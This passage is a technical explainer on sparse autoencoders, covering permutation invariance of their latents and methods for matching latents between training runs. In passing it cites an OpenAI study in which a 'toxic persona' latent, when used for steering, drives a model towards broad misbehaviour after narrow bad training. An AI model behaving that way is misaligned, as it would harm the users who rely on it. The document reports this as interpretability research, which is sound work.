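# Permutation invariance of sparse autoencoder dictionaries: comparing and selecting learned features

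## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how its features are numbered

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyse the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from the thousands or millions it has learned. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The directions are numbered, but their order is arbitrary. Shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes, a property called permutation invariance. Direction 3,450 in one SAE therefore has no special relation to direction 3,450 in another, even when both were trained on the same model and the same data. Anyone comparing two SAEs has to distinguish differences in order from differences in what the SAEs learned.

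### From neurons to directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer model whose activation vectors have 512 entries, one for each neuron in the layer.

Such a vector usually can't be interpreted by finding out what each neuron responds to and then checking which neurons are active, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in that small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and knowing that one is active reveals little about what the model is representing.

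A popular explanation is superposition. Under this explanation, a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept with a combination of neurons, or a direction in the space of activation vectors, and these directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If this is right, we should look for more directions than there are neurons, with only a few active on any one token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used SAEs to search for such directions, and automated scoring rated the results more interpretable than directions from other methods. Bricken and colleagues reached similar findings in parallel.

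### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries into a code $z$ with $M$ entries, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$. The decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i d_i$$

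Here $d_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix, the direction that entry $i$ of the code contributes. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix and a bias determine how strongly entry $i$ responds to an input. The function $\sigma$ makes the code sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero.

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training minimises

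$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the entries of the code, so any activation increases the loss. Training therefore drives the entries that aren't needed for reconstruction to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that are. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage by freezing the decoder and the choice of active entries, then refitting only the sizes of those entries. In ReLU SAEs the refitted values were higher on average, which suggests that the penalty had shrunk them.

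Their alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest entries on each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. No penalty shrinks the activations, and the researcher sets the sparsity directly instead of tuning $\lambda$. The refitting test showed no upward bias for TopK.

Two later variants loosen the rule that every token gets exactly $k$ entries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, so some tokens use more entries than others. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, mostly uses JumpReLU, which gives each entry its own learned threshold. The loss penalises the number of active entries instead of the sum of their values.

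In the ReLU version, doubling the length of a decoder direction and halving the matching activation leaves the reconstruction unchanged but lowers the L1 penalty. Training could keep shrinking the penalty this way without making the code any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at length 1, which is now the usual rule; McDougall and colleagues, for instance, rescale the columns after every training update. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the lengths vary and multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. Fixing the lengths removes the freedom to rescale features, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, but the features can still be reordered.

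The standard score for reconstruction is explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Some papers report only the fraction, as the variance left unexplained; Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, do this. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model of Anthropic's from 2024, each explained at least 65% of the variance.

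### Latents, features and dictionaries

Terminology varies between papers. Bricken and colleagues call the numbered units features, while Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, call the whole code "the latent". Paulo and Belrose distinguish latents from features, which matters when comparing training runs. A latent is one numbered unit of one SAE, consisting of an encoder row, its bias and the matching decoder direction. A feature is the pattern or concept that the latent represents. Two SAEs can share a feature but not a latent, because each latent belongs to one set of weights.

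Latents and features can fail to match one to one even within a single SAE. Bricken and colleagues found a latent, number 3450, that responds to Arabic script but not to the Arabic prefix "al-", which activates latent 3134 instead. When the model's vocabulary splits an Arabic character into two tokens, latent 3399 fires on the first and latent 3450 on the second. Whether these latents represent one feature or several narrower ones depends partly on how finely one divides features.

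The dictionary is the full set of decoder directions, and its width is the number of directions. Width can overstate how many latents an SAE uses. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had about 34 million latents, roughly 65% never fired across a sample of 10 million tokens.

### A worked example with three latents

Take activation vectors with only two entries and an SAE with three latents, whose decoder directions are

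$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = (0, 1), \quad d_3 = (0.6, 0.8).$$

Each of the three decoder columns has length 1. The encoder is the decoder transposed, so its rows are the same three vectors. The autoencoder has no biases and uses TopK with $k = 1$.

Now feed in $x = (1.2, 1.6)$. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each row, which gives the pre-activations, the values before TopK:

- Latent 1: $1 \times 1.2 + 0 \times 1.6 = 1.2$
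- Latent 2: $0 \times 1.2 + 1 \times 1.6 = 1.6$
- Latent 3: $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.0$

TopK keeps the 2.0 and zeroes the others, so the code is $(0, 0, 2.0)$. The decoder returns $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$, which is exactly the input.

Latents 1 and 2 could together have reconstructed the same input, with activations 1.2 and 1.6, but that would take two active latents instead of one. An L1 penalty would also favour latent 3, since its activation of 2.0 is less than their total of 2.8. Reconstruction is slightly worse for other inputs. For $(1, 1)$ the pre-activations are 1, 1 and 1.4, so latent 3 is again the active one, and the reconstruction is $(0.84, 1.12)$, with a squared error of 0.04.

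Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. For directions of length 1, it is just the dot product. In the example, it is 0 between $d_1$ and $d_2$, 0.6 between $d_1$ and $d_3$, and 0.8 between $d_2$ and $d_3$. Three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and for the same reason any dictionary with more directions than its space has dimensions must have some overlap.

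Ablation tests what a latent does by subtracting its contribution, $z_i d_i$, from the activation vector and running the rest of the model on the result. Ablating latent 3 on the input $(1.2, 1.6)$ leaves $(0, 0)$. On $(1, 1)$ it leaves $(0.16, -0.12)$, the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Ablating latent 1 or latent 2 on either input changes nothing, because neither latent is active.

The example is simpler than practice, where the encoder and decoder can usually diverge during training. When Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction was only 0.5. Two latents can therefore add the same direction to the reconstruction while responding to different inputs.

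### The index becomes the name

The latents of a newly trained SAE have no labels. To find out what a latent represents, researchers typically collect inputs that activate it and ask a language model to summarise them. They then record the summary under the latent's index.

Bricken and colleagues gave features names such as A/1/3450, where A is the language model, 1 is the SAE training run and 3450 is the position in the dictionary. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, and ablating this feature worsened the model's predictions of Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues used the same naming style for their Golden Gate Bridge feature, 34M/31164353. They used this feature for steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. When they held its activation at ten times the highest observed value,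 Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge.

Other work also refers to features by number. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of how bad training on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly, traces much of the effect to "latent #10", which it also calls the "toxic persona" latent. This latent activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it pushes the original model towards misbehaviour.

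Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, uses the same convention. According to its guide *SAE Features*, each feature has an ID consisting of the model, the SAE and the index. The site attaches explanations, scores and comments to this ID. For example, the feature at index 512 of one SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has a machine-written explanation about web links and references to external resources. The site's search tool covers 50 million latents and other vectors.

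All of this works well while everyone uses the same SAE file.

### What breaks when someone retrains the SAE

Suppose a second run of the three-latent example learns the same three directions but stores them in the order $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$. It reconstructs every input just as the first run did. But a note from the first run that "latent 3 carries the input $(1.2, 1.6)$; ablating it removes everything" is false for the second run, because that latent is now in position 1. Latent 3 is now inactive on that input, so ablating it has no effect.

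Real SAEs behave the same way. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. Latent 1817 of one run fires on adverbs of frequency such as "often". Its counterpart in another run, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, is latent 66. Bricken and colleagues had to search in a similar way for a partner to A/1/3450 in a second dictionary, and found it at B/1/1334, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two latents' activations over about 41 million tokens. (Their second dictionary came from a second language model with its own seed, so that comparison mixes two sources of difference.)

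Index 1817 also exists in the new SAE, so a script that looks up its label, ablates it or steers with it will run without an error but use an unrelated latent. A steering strength chosen for the old SAE may not suit the new one either. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which steers Llama, Qwen and Gemma models through publicly released SAEs, sets the strength separately for each model family because the lengths of the decoder vectors differ. The new SAE may also lack the feature entirely, in which case renumbering its latents will not recover it.

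Retraining an SAE from new random weights changes how its features are numbered, but starting from already trained weights can preserve the numbering. McDougall and colleagues start their SAEs for chat-tuned models from the finished weights of the SAEs for the base models, so they can compare the two directly.

To replicate a finding about latent #10 with a newly trained SAE, a researcher first needs to know which of the new latents, if any, plays the same role. Even with a good candidate, carrying an ablation from one seed to another assumes that the feature belongs to the model and not to one training run of the SAE, as Li (2026) points out in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

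Reusing labels is useful mostly because generating new ones takes a lot of computation. Paulo and Belrose's labelling pipeline shows a 70-billion-parameter language model 40 examples for each latent before it writes an explanation. For an SAE with 32,768 latents, that is about 1.3 million examples, not counting any used to score the explanations. Gao and colleagues have trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents. Transferring old labels to a new SAE would save most of this work, provided the latents are paired correctly.

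People choosing between SAEs can tell little from the usual scores about whether the features match. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer of DINOv2, an image model, and all five left between 10.4% and 10.5% of the variance unexplained. Scores that close don't show whether the five dictionaries contain the same features. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) want developers to report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity, especially for SAEs that others will reuse. Measuring agreement takes at least two runs of the same configuration, which most users of a published SAE do not have. Gemma Scope 2 provides extra seeds for part of its collection.

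## Why reordering the latents changes nothing

The simplest SAE to compare with a trained one is a shuffled copy of it. Paulo and Belrose describe making one by randomly permuting the rows of the encoder matrix and rearranging the columns of the decoder matrix to match. The copy's weights may look very different from the original's, but its output is the same on every input. The proof shows which parts of the SAE must be permuted together and what condition the activation rule $\sigma$ must satisfy.

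### The two permutations cancel

A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column, and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying a code by $P$ rearranges its entries. Multiplying the result by the transpose $P^\top$ puts them back, so $P^\top P$ is the identity matrix $I$.

Write $u = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$ for the pre-activations of the original SAE. The shuffled copy has the weights

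$$W'_{\text{enc}} = P\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\text{enc}} = P\,b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}P^\top .$$

The decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ stays as it is, because it belongs to the activation vector and not to any latent. The copy's pre-activations are

$$u' = P\,W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + P\,b_{\text{enc}} = P\,u .$$

If $\sigma(Pu) = P\sigma(u)$, the copy's code is $z' = Pz$, which is the old code in the new order. The decoder then gives

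$$\hat{x}' = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}P^\top P\,z = b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = \hat{x}.$$

Put less formally, the reconstruction is a sum of contributions $z_i d_i$, and a sum has the same value in any order. (On a real computer the last digits can differ, because rounding depends on the order of addition.)

Peter and Søgaard give the same argument with the matrices transposed. Their formula multiplies the encoder by $P$ on the right but the bias by $P$ on the left, which moves the biases by the inverse permutation. This is presumably a slip. The formula is still correct when $P$ only swaps latents in pairs, but for most other permutations, code that copied it literally would attach biases to the wrong latents.

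In the three-latent example, the second run stored the directions in the order $d_3, d_1, d_2$. The matrix for that reordering is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

On the input $(1.2, 1.6)$, the original pre-activations were $(1.2, 1.6, 2.0)$, so the new ones are $(2.0, 1.2, 1.6)$. TopK with $k = 1$ leaves the code $(2.0, 0, 0)$. The first decoder column is now $(0.6, 0.8)$, so the output is still $(1.2, 1.6)$. The reconstruction errors are also unchanged. On $(1, 1)$, both the original and the copy return $(0.84, 1.12)$, with a squared error of 0.04.

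If we permute the encoder but not the decoder, the code on $(1.2, 1.6)$ is still $(2.0, 0, 0)$, but the first decoder column is $(1, 0)$, so the output is $(2.0, 0)$ and the squared error is 3.2. On the input $(1, 0)$, which the original SAE reconstructs exactly, the mismatched SAE returns $(0, 1)$. Its squared error is 2, whereas returning all zeros would give 1. Neither case raises an exception, so anyone who sorts the latents of an SAE should check that its reconstruction error hasn't changed.

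### What the activation rule must satisfy

The proof needed one property of $\sigma$, permutation equivariance, which means that reordering the pre-activations and then applying $\sigma$ gives the same result as applying $\sigma$ and then reordering. The code is also equivariant, since its entries change order along with the latents, while the reconstruction is invariant.

Any activation that applies the same function to each entry separately, as ReLU does, is permutation-equivariant. JumpReLU is also equivariant if we reorder the thresholds along with the latents, as we do the biases.

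TopK isn't elementwise, because whether an entry survives depends on the others. It is equivariant all the same. Let $t$ be the $k$-th largest pre-activation, and suppose the next largest is strictly smaller. Then

$$\text{TopK}(u)_i = \begin{cases} u_i & \text{if } u_i \ge t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cutoff $t$ depends on the values in $u$, not their order, so reordering leaves it unchanged. The activation function then compares every entry with $t$. Gao and colleagues make a similar point when they describe a TopK SAE without an encoder bias as a JumpReLU SAE with a new threshold for each input. BatchTopK works the same way, but with one cutoff for a whole batch.

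Ties between pre-activations are the exception, because reordering can change which latent is kept. On the input $(2, 1)$, latents 1 and 3 of the example both have pre-activation 2.0, but only one can be kept. If the software keeps whichever comes first, the original SAE uses $d_1$ and returns $(2, 0)$, while the reordered copy uses $d_3$ and returns $(1.2, 1.6)$. Both reconstructions have a squared error of 1.

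Ties matter little in practice. Exact ties are rare when activations vary continuously, though rounding to 16-bit numbers makes them more common, and ties between zeros are harmless because a zero adds nothing to the reconstruction. Ties can also change the output without any reordering. According to the documentation for *torch.topk*, the TopK function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, the indices of tied elements can vary from one call to the next, so even a single SAE can give different outputs for the same tied input.

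Most reorderings do change the output if the selection rule divides the latents into fixed blocks by position, say 1 to 100 and 101 to 200, and keeps the strongest in each block. This is because a latent moved to another block is compared with different latents.

### Reordering does not require independence

Peter and Søgaard instead attribute the invariance to the "conditional independence" of the latents given the input. They argue that the latents can go in any order because each activation depends only on that latent's own encoder weights and bias. This is true of ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but their experiments use only TopK SAEs, where a latent's activation also depends on the other latents' pre-activations.

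The example shows the competition. On $(1.2, 1.6)$, latent 2 has a pre-activation of 1.6 and an activation of 0, because latent 3 is stronger. Delete latent 3 and latent 2 becomes active at 1.6, although neither its weights nor the input has changed. (In the statistical sense, conditional independence does hold, but trivially: once the input is fixed, a trained SAE has no randomness left.)

Their conclusion about reordering is still correct, since equivariance is enough. The difference matters when deleting latents. Removing some latents from a ReLU SAE leaves the activations of the rest unchanged, but in a TopK SAE it can activate latents that were previously outside the top k. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained the 256 Llama 3.1 8B SAEs in *Llama Scope* with TopK and then switched them to a fixed threshold, partly so that a latent would no longer be inactive just because others are stronger.

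### Training has no preferred order either

Training an ordinary SAE also treats all positions alike, which is needed to explain why two training runs store their features in different orders.

Reordering an SAE's latents doesn't change its loss. The reconstruction stays the same, so the reconstruction error does too. The L1 penalty sums the entries of the code, and the sum is the same in any order. So is the number of active entries, which the JumpReLU loss counts. The version of the L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction is also unchanged, because each activation keeps the same decoder direction.

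Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights, and $P\theta$ for the same weights with the latents reordered. Then $\mathcal{L}(P\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, and differentiating gives $\nabla\mathcal{L}(P\theta) = P\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore satisfies

$$P\theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(P\theta) = P\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\big).$$

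Shuffling the latents and then taking a training step gives the same weights as taking the step and then shuffling. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exchangeability in Neural Network Architectures and its Application to Dynamic Pruning*, prove this for neural networks in general and note that the proof extends to other optimisers. Adam, the usual optimiser for SAEs, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. These averages start at zero and are shuffled along with the weights, so the result holds for Adam too. Applying it to every step shows that two runs on the same data in the same order, with starting weights that differ only by a shuffle, finish as shuffled copies of each other (again ignoring rounding).

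Real runs start from random weights. Gao and colleagues choose each latent's decoder direction uniformly at random and point its encoder row the same way, so the latents' starting weights are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the latents leaves the joint distribution of their weights unchanged. Yi and colleagues prove that exchangeable starting weights are still exchangeable after training, and *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs* (2018) made the same observation for simpler networks. Every order of a given trained dictionary was therefore equally likely. For example, the latent for frequency adverbs, which is number 1817 in one of Paulo and Belrose's runs, was equally likely to end up at any other position.

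Exchangeable latents need not be independent. Training adjusts them all to reduce the same reconstruction error, so what one latent learns affects what is left for the others to learn.

The result also does not cover runs that share their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection used the same seed. They suspect this is why another group succeeded in aligning features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. When two SAEs share starting weights, a latent's index can be informative, because latent 500, for example, starts with the same weights in both.

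A training objective can also be designed to break the symmetry by giving positions different roles. For example, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) points out that if a dictionary must list its features by how often they occur, the only permutation still allowed is the identity.

### How many orders there are

Three latents can be ordered in $3! = 6$ ways. A dictionary of width 16,384, which is small by current standards, has $16{,}384!$ possible orders, a number with about 62,000 digits. That is too many to try, so comparing dictionaries requires a matching algorithm.

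In a random reordering of $M$ latents, each latent has a $1/M$ chance of keeping its index, so on average one latent does, whatever the width. Comparing an SAE of width 16,384 with a shuffled copy of itself, index by index, would therefore give an average of one match and 16,383 mismatches, even though the two SAEs are the same function.

### Changes of scale and sign

Rescaling a latent can also leave the output unchanged. Under ReLU, one can multiply the latent's encoder row and bias by any positive number $\alpha$ and divide its decoder direction by $\alpha$, because $\text{ReLU}(\alpha u) = \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(u)$.

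Holding the decoder directions at length 1 during training rules this out, but one can also set the lengths to 1 afterwards. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a recipe in which the lengths vary during training and the finished SAE is then converted to one with directions of length 1. The conversion uses the same rescaling, with $\alpha$ equal to the length of each latent's decoder direction, so the predictions are identical.

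Under TopK, rescaling a single latent can change the output by changing the ranking. In the example, doubling latent 1's encoder row to $(2, 0)$ and halving its decoder direction to $(0.5, 0)$ makes the pre-activations on $(1.2, 1.6)$ equal to 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0. Latent 1 now ranks above latent 3, so the output changes from $(1.2, 1.6)$ to $(1.2, 0)$. Only multiplying all the latents by the same factor is sure to preserve the ranking.

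He and colleagues avoid this by ranking latents by activation times decoder length. The scores in the example are $2.4 \times 0.5 = 1.2$, 1.6 and 2.0, so latent 3 ranks first again and rescaling is harmless. Gao and colleagues keep the ordinary ranking and fix the decoder lengths at 1. They note that a TopK SAE doesn't strictly need this, since it has no L1 penalty that rescaling could lower, but found that it slightly improved reconstruction.

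A latent's sign is arbitrary only if codes can be negative. Reversing the signs of its encoder row, decoder direction and any bias turns $z_i d_i$ into $(-z_i)(-d_i)$, which is the same vector. This fails under ReLU, because a pre-activation of 2.0 becomes −2.0 and the latent switches off. It works under AbsTopK, which keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses AbsTopK and therefore treats two SAEs as equivalent if they differ by a signed permutation, which reorders latents and may also reverse some of them. In a ReLU or ordinary TopK SAE, $d$ and $-d$ belong to different latents, and trained dictionaries often contain both.

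### Older versions of the same idea

An SAE is a neural network with one hidden layer, and researchers knew that such networks have this symmetry long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), a paper on merging separately trained networks, credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with noting in 1990 that swapping two hidden units, along with their weights, leaves a network's function unchanged. In a deeper network, the units in each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the other layers, as *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) describes.

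The language model fixes the order of the entries in the activation vector, so only the SAE's latents can be reordered. Decoder directions from two SAEs trained at the same point in the same model therefore lie in the same space, and their cosine similarity is meaningful. In this respect, SAEs are easier to compare than most networks, including separately trained language models, which have no such common space.

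Independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals such as several voices on several microphones, has a similar ambiguity. It models the recordings as $x = As$, where $s$ holds the unknown sources and $A$ the unknown mixing weights. Reordering the sources and the columns of $A$ in the same way leaves the recordings unchanged, as does scaling a source up and its column down by the same factor. The recordings therefore can't be used to determine the sources' order or original loudness.

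*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) proves that, if certain assumptions hold, a specialised autoencoder learns the true directions, apart from their order and scale. The permutation argument alone does not guarantee this for an ordinary SAE.

### Numbering and content

Reordering an SAE's latents leaves its behavior unchanged, but two SAEs can also score equally well when neither is a reordering of the other. Changing the third direction in the example from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, and its encoder row to match, gives a dictionary of the same width whose pairwise cosines are again 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If the data consist of $(1.2, 1.6)$ and $(1.6, 1.2)$ in equal numbers, each SAE reconstructs one of these inputs exactly and the other with a squared error of about 0.31, so their average errors are equal. But no reordering turns one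 dictionary into the other, because the best pairing gives the third latents a cosine of 0.96, and a reordering would give exactly 1.

Some differences between two SAEs can rule out a pure reordering without matching their latents. Shuffling the latents doesn't change the explained variance, the number of latents that never fire or the spread of firing rates. If two SAEs differ on any of these for the same inputs, they differ in something other than latent order.

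A permutation moves a latent's encoder row, bias and decoder direction together, so a latent that has only been renumbered keeps both its direction and its activations. Even a cosine of exactly 1 between two decoder directions doesn't show that the latents are the same one under different numbers. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire on the same input, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can also always fire together, in fixed proportion, while their decoder directions are at right angles.

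Nelson and colleagues build this into their definition of an identifiable SAE. Take two independent runs with codes $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ and dictionaries $D$ and $D'$. In the limit of infinite data, there must be a single signed permutation $\Pi$ for which

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon_z \quad \text{and} \quad \|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \epsilon_D ,$$

with the first condition holding on essentially every input. The tolerances $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$ allow for small differences. Using the same $\Pi$ in both conditions matters, because otherwise one pairing could line up the directions and another the activations.

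Comparing an SAE with a shuffled copy of itself is a good test of any comparison method, because the result should be complete agreement. Paulo and Belrose choose their matching procedure with this requirement in mind. If a method passes this test but still finds no close match for a latent from another run, renumbering can't be the reason, because a permutation changes only where each latent is stored.

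## Matching the latents of two dictionaries

Separately trained SAEs number their latents independently, so anyone who wants to know whether two of them learned the same features first has to pair the latents up. Most papers do this from the weights alone, and the full procedure has five steps:

1. Scale every decoder direction to length 1.
2. Compute the cosine between every direction in one dictionary and every direction in the other.
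3. Pair the latents with a matching rule.
4. Choose a cosine above which a pair counts as a match.
5. Summarise the result in a score, and compare it with the score of random dictionaries.

*PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve differential equations, uses a typical protocol. It trains three SAEs from different seeds, matches the latents of each pair, and reports the mean and median cosine of the matched latents, along with the shares of them with cosines above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

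### The cosine matrix

Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ hold the decoder directions of runs A and B as columns, each scaled to length 1. The entry $C_{ij}$ of $C = D_A^\top D_B$ is then the cosine between direction $a_i$ of run A and direction $b_j$ of run B. If run B is a shuffled copy of run A, every row and every column of $C$ contains a 1.

Papers differ on whether to keep the sign of the cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose keep it, while Song and colleagues take absolute values because they treat two dictionaries as equivalent even if some directions are reversed. In a ReLU or TopK SAE, where a latent's sign isn't arbitrary, taking absolute values would count a pair with a cosine of −0.9 as a close match. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAEs and drops it only for principal components (the directions along which data vary most), whose signs are arbitrary.

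Cosines can also mislead when all the directions share an offset, because a cosine measures the angle between two vectors from the origin. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered the activation vectors of one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Subtracting the average activation vector from the data lowered the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. For the image model DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

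An ordinary SAE's decoder bias can absorb the offset, so its directions needn't contain it. The problem is worse for archetypal SAEs, the variant Brzozowski and Chung examine, because they build their decoder directions from cluster centres. Without centring, the offset would make two such dictionaries look similar whatever they had learned.

### Nearest-neighbour, greedy and optimal matching

Suppose run A has two directions in a plane, at 30° and 85°, and run B has two at 55° and 0°. The cosines are:

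| | $b_1$ (55°) | $b_2$ (0°) |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ (30°) | 0.906 | 0.866 |
| $a_2$ (85°) | 0.866 | 0.087 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the latent in B that has the highest cosine similarity to it. Here both A latents match $b_1$, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.886. Neither matches $b_2$, although it is only 30° from $a_1$.

Greedy matching picks the highest cosine in the table, removes that row and column, and repeats. Here it pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$ at 0.906, which leaves only $b_2$ for $a_2$, at 0.087, for a mean of 0.497. Greedy matching can't do much worse than this relative to the best pairing. If no cosine is negative, its total is at least half the best possible, because each pick rules out at most two pairs of the best matching, neither of which has a higher cosine.

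Optimal assignment looks for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{M} C_{i,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all permutations. In the example it pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, both at 0.866. The first latent loses 0.040 compared with greedy matching and the second gains 0.779.

The Hungarian algorithm finds this optimum without trying every permutation. In one common version, it adds the A latents one at a time. If a new latent's best partner is already taken, it finds the chain of reassignments that gives the highest total. In the example, $a_1$ is first paired with $b_1$. The algorithm can then pair $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total of 0.993, or move $a_1$ to $b_2$ and pair $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 1.732.

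Such conflicts seem uncommon in trained SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm paired most latents with their nearest neighbours, and that the exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result: of the latents that at least one rule matched, both matched 97.8%.

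The matching rule makes little difference when estimating how many latents two runs share. It matters more for transferring labels, because nearest-neighbour matching can give one new latent two old labels and leave another with none.

### Memory and time

At width 131,072, $C$ has about 17.2 billion entries, which take up about 69 GB as 32-bit numbers and twice that in a solver that works in 64-bit numbers. At width 16,384, the 32-bit matrix takes up only about 1.1 GB. For two SAEs as wide as the largest one Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 34 million latents, it would take up about 4.6 million GB.

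The Hungarian algorithm may have to examine most of the matrix each time it adds a latent, so its running time grows with the cube of the width. One comparison at width 65,536 took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor. A comparison at twice that width could take eight times as long, or roughly a day.

Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less time and memory than the Hungarian algorithm. A program can compute $C$ in blocks and keep only the largest entry of each row, so it never stores the full matrix. Brzozowski and Chung use nearest-neighbour matching to track two runs throughout training and the Hungarian algorithm only for the final dictionaries. The work in nearest-neighbour matching still grows with the square of the width, because it compares every latent in one dictionary with every latent in the other, although Brzozowski and Chung call it linear-time.

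Another option is to discard every pair below the threshold and then find the one-to-one matching with the most pairs, called a maximum-cardinality matching. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses this rule with a threshold of 0.7, and also a stricter rule that drops any pair in which either latent has another candidate above 0.7. In the planar example, the first rule gives two pairs and the stricter one gives none. A large gap between the two counts would mean that many latents have more than one plausible partner.

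### Similarity scores

The oldest score in common use is the mean maximum cosine,

$$\text{MMCS}(A, B) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max_j C_{ij},$$

which Brzozowski and Chung trace to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and others. It averages the nearest-neighbour cosines, so it equals 0.886 in the planar example. It can't be lower than the average under optimal assignment, since no latent's assigned cosine exceeds its maximum. Because latents can share partners, the score can be high even when much of run B has no counterpart in run A. Swapping the two runs can therefore change the result, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the two directions.

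Song and colleagues' score is the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient, or PW-MCC. It is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching:

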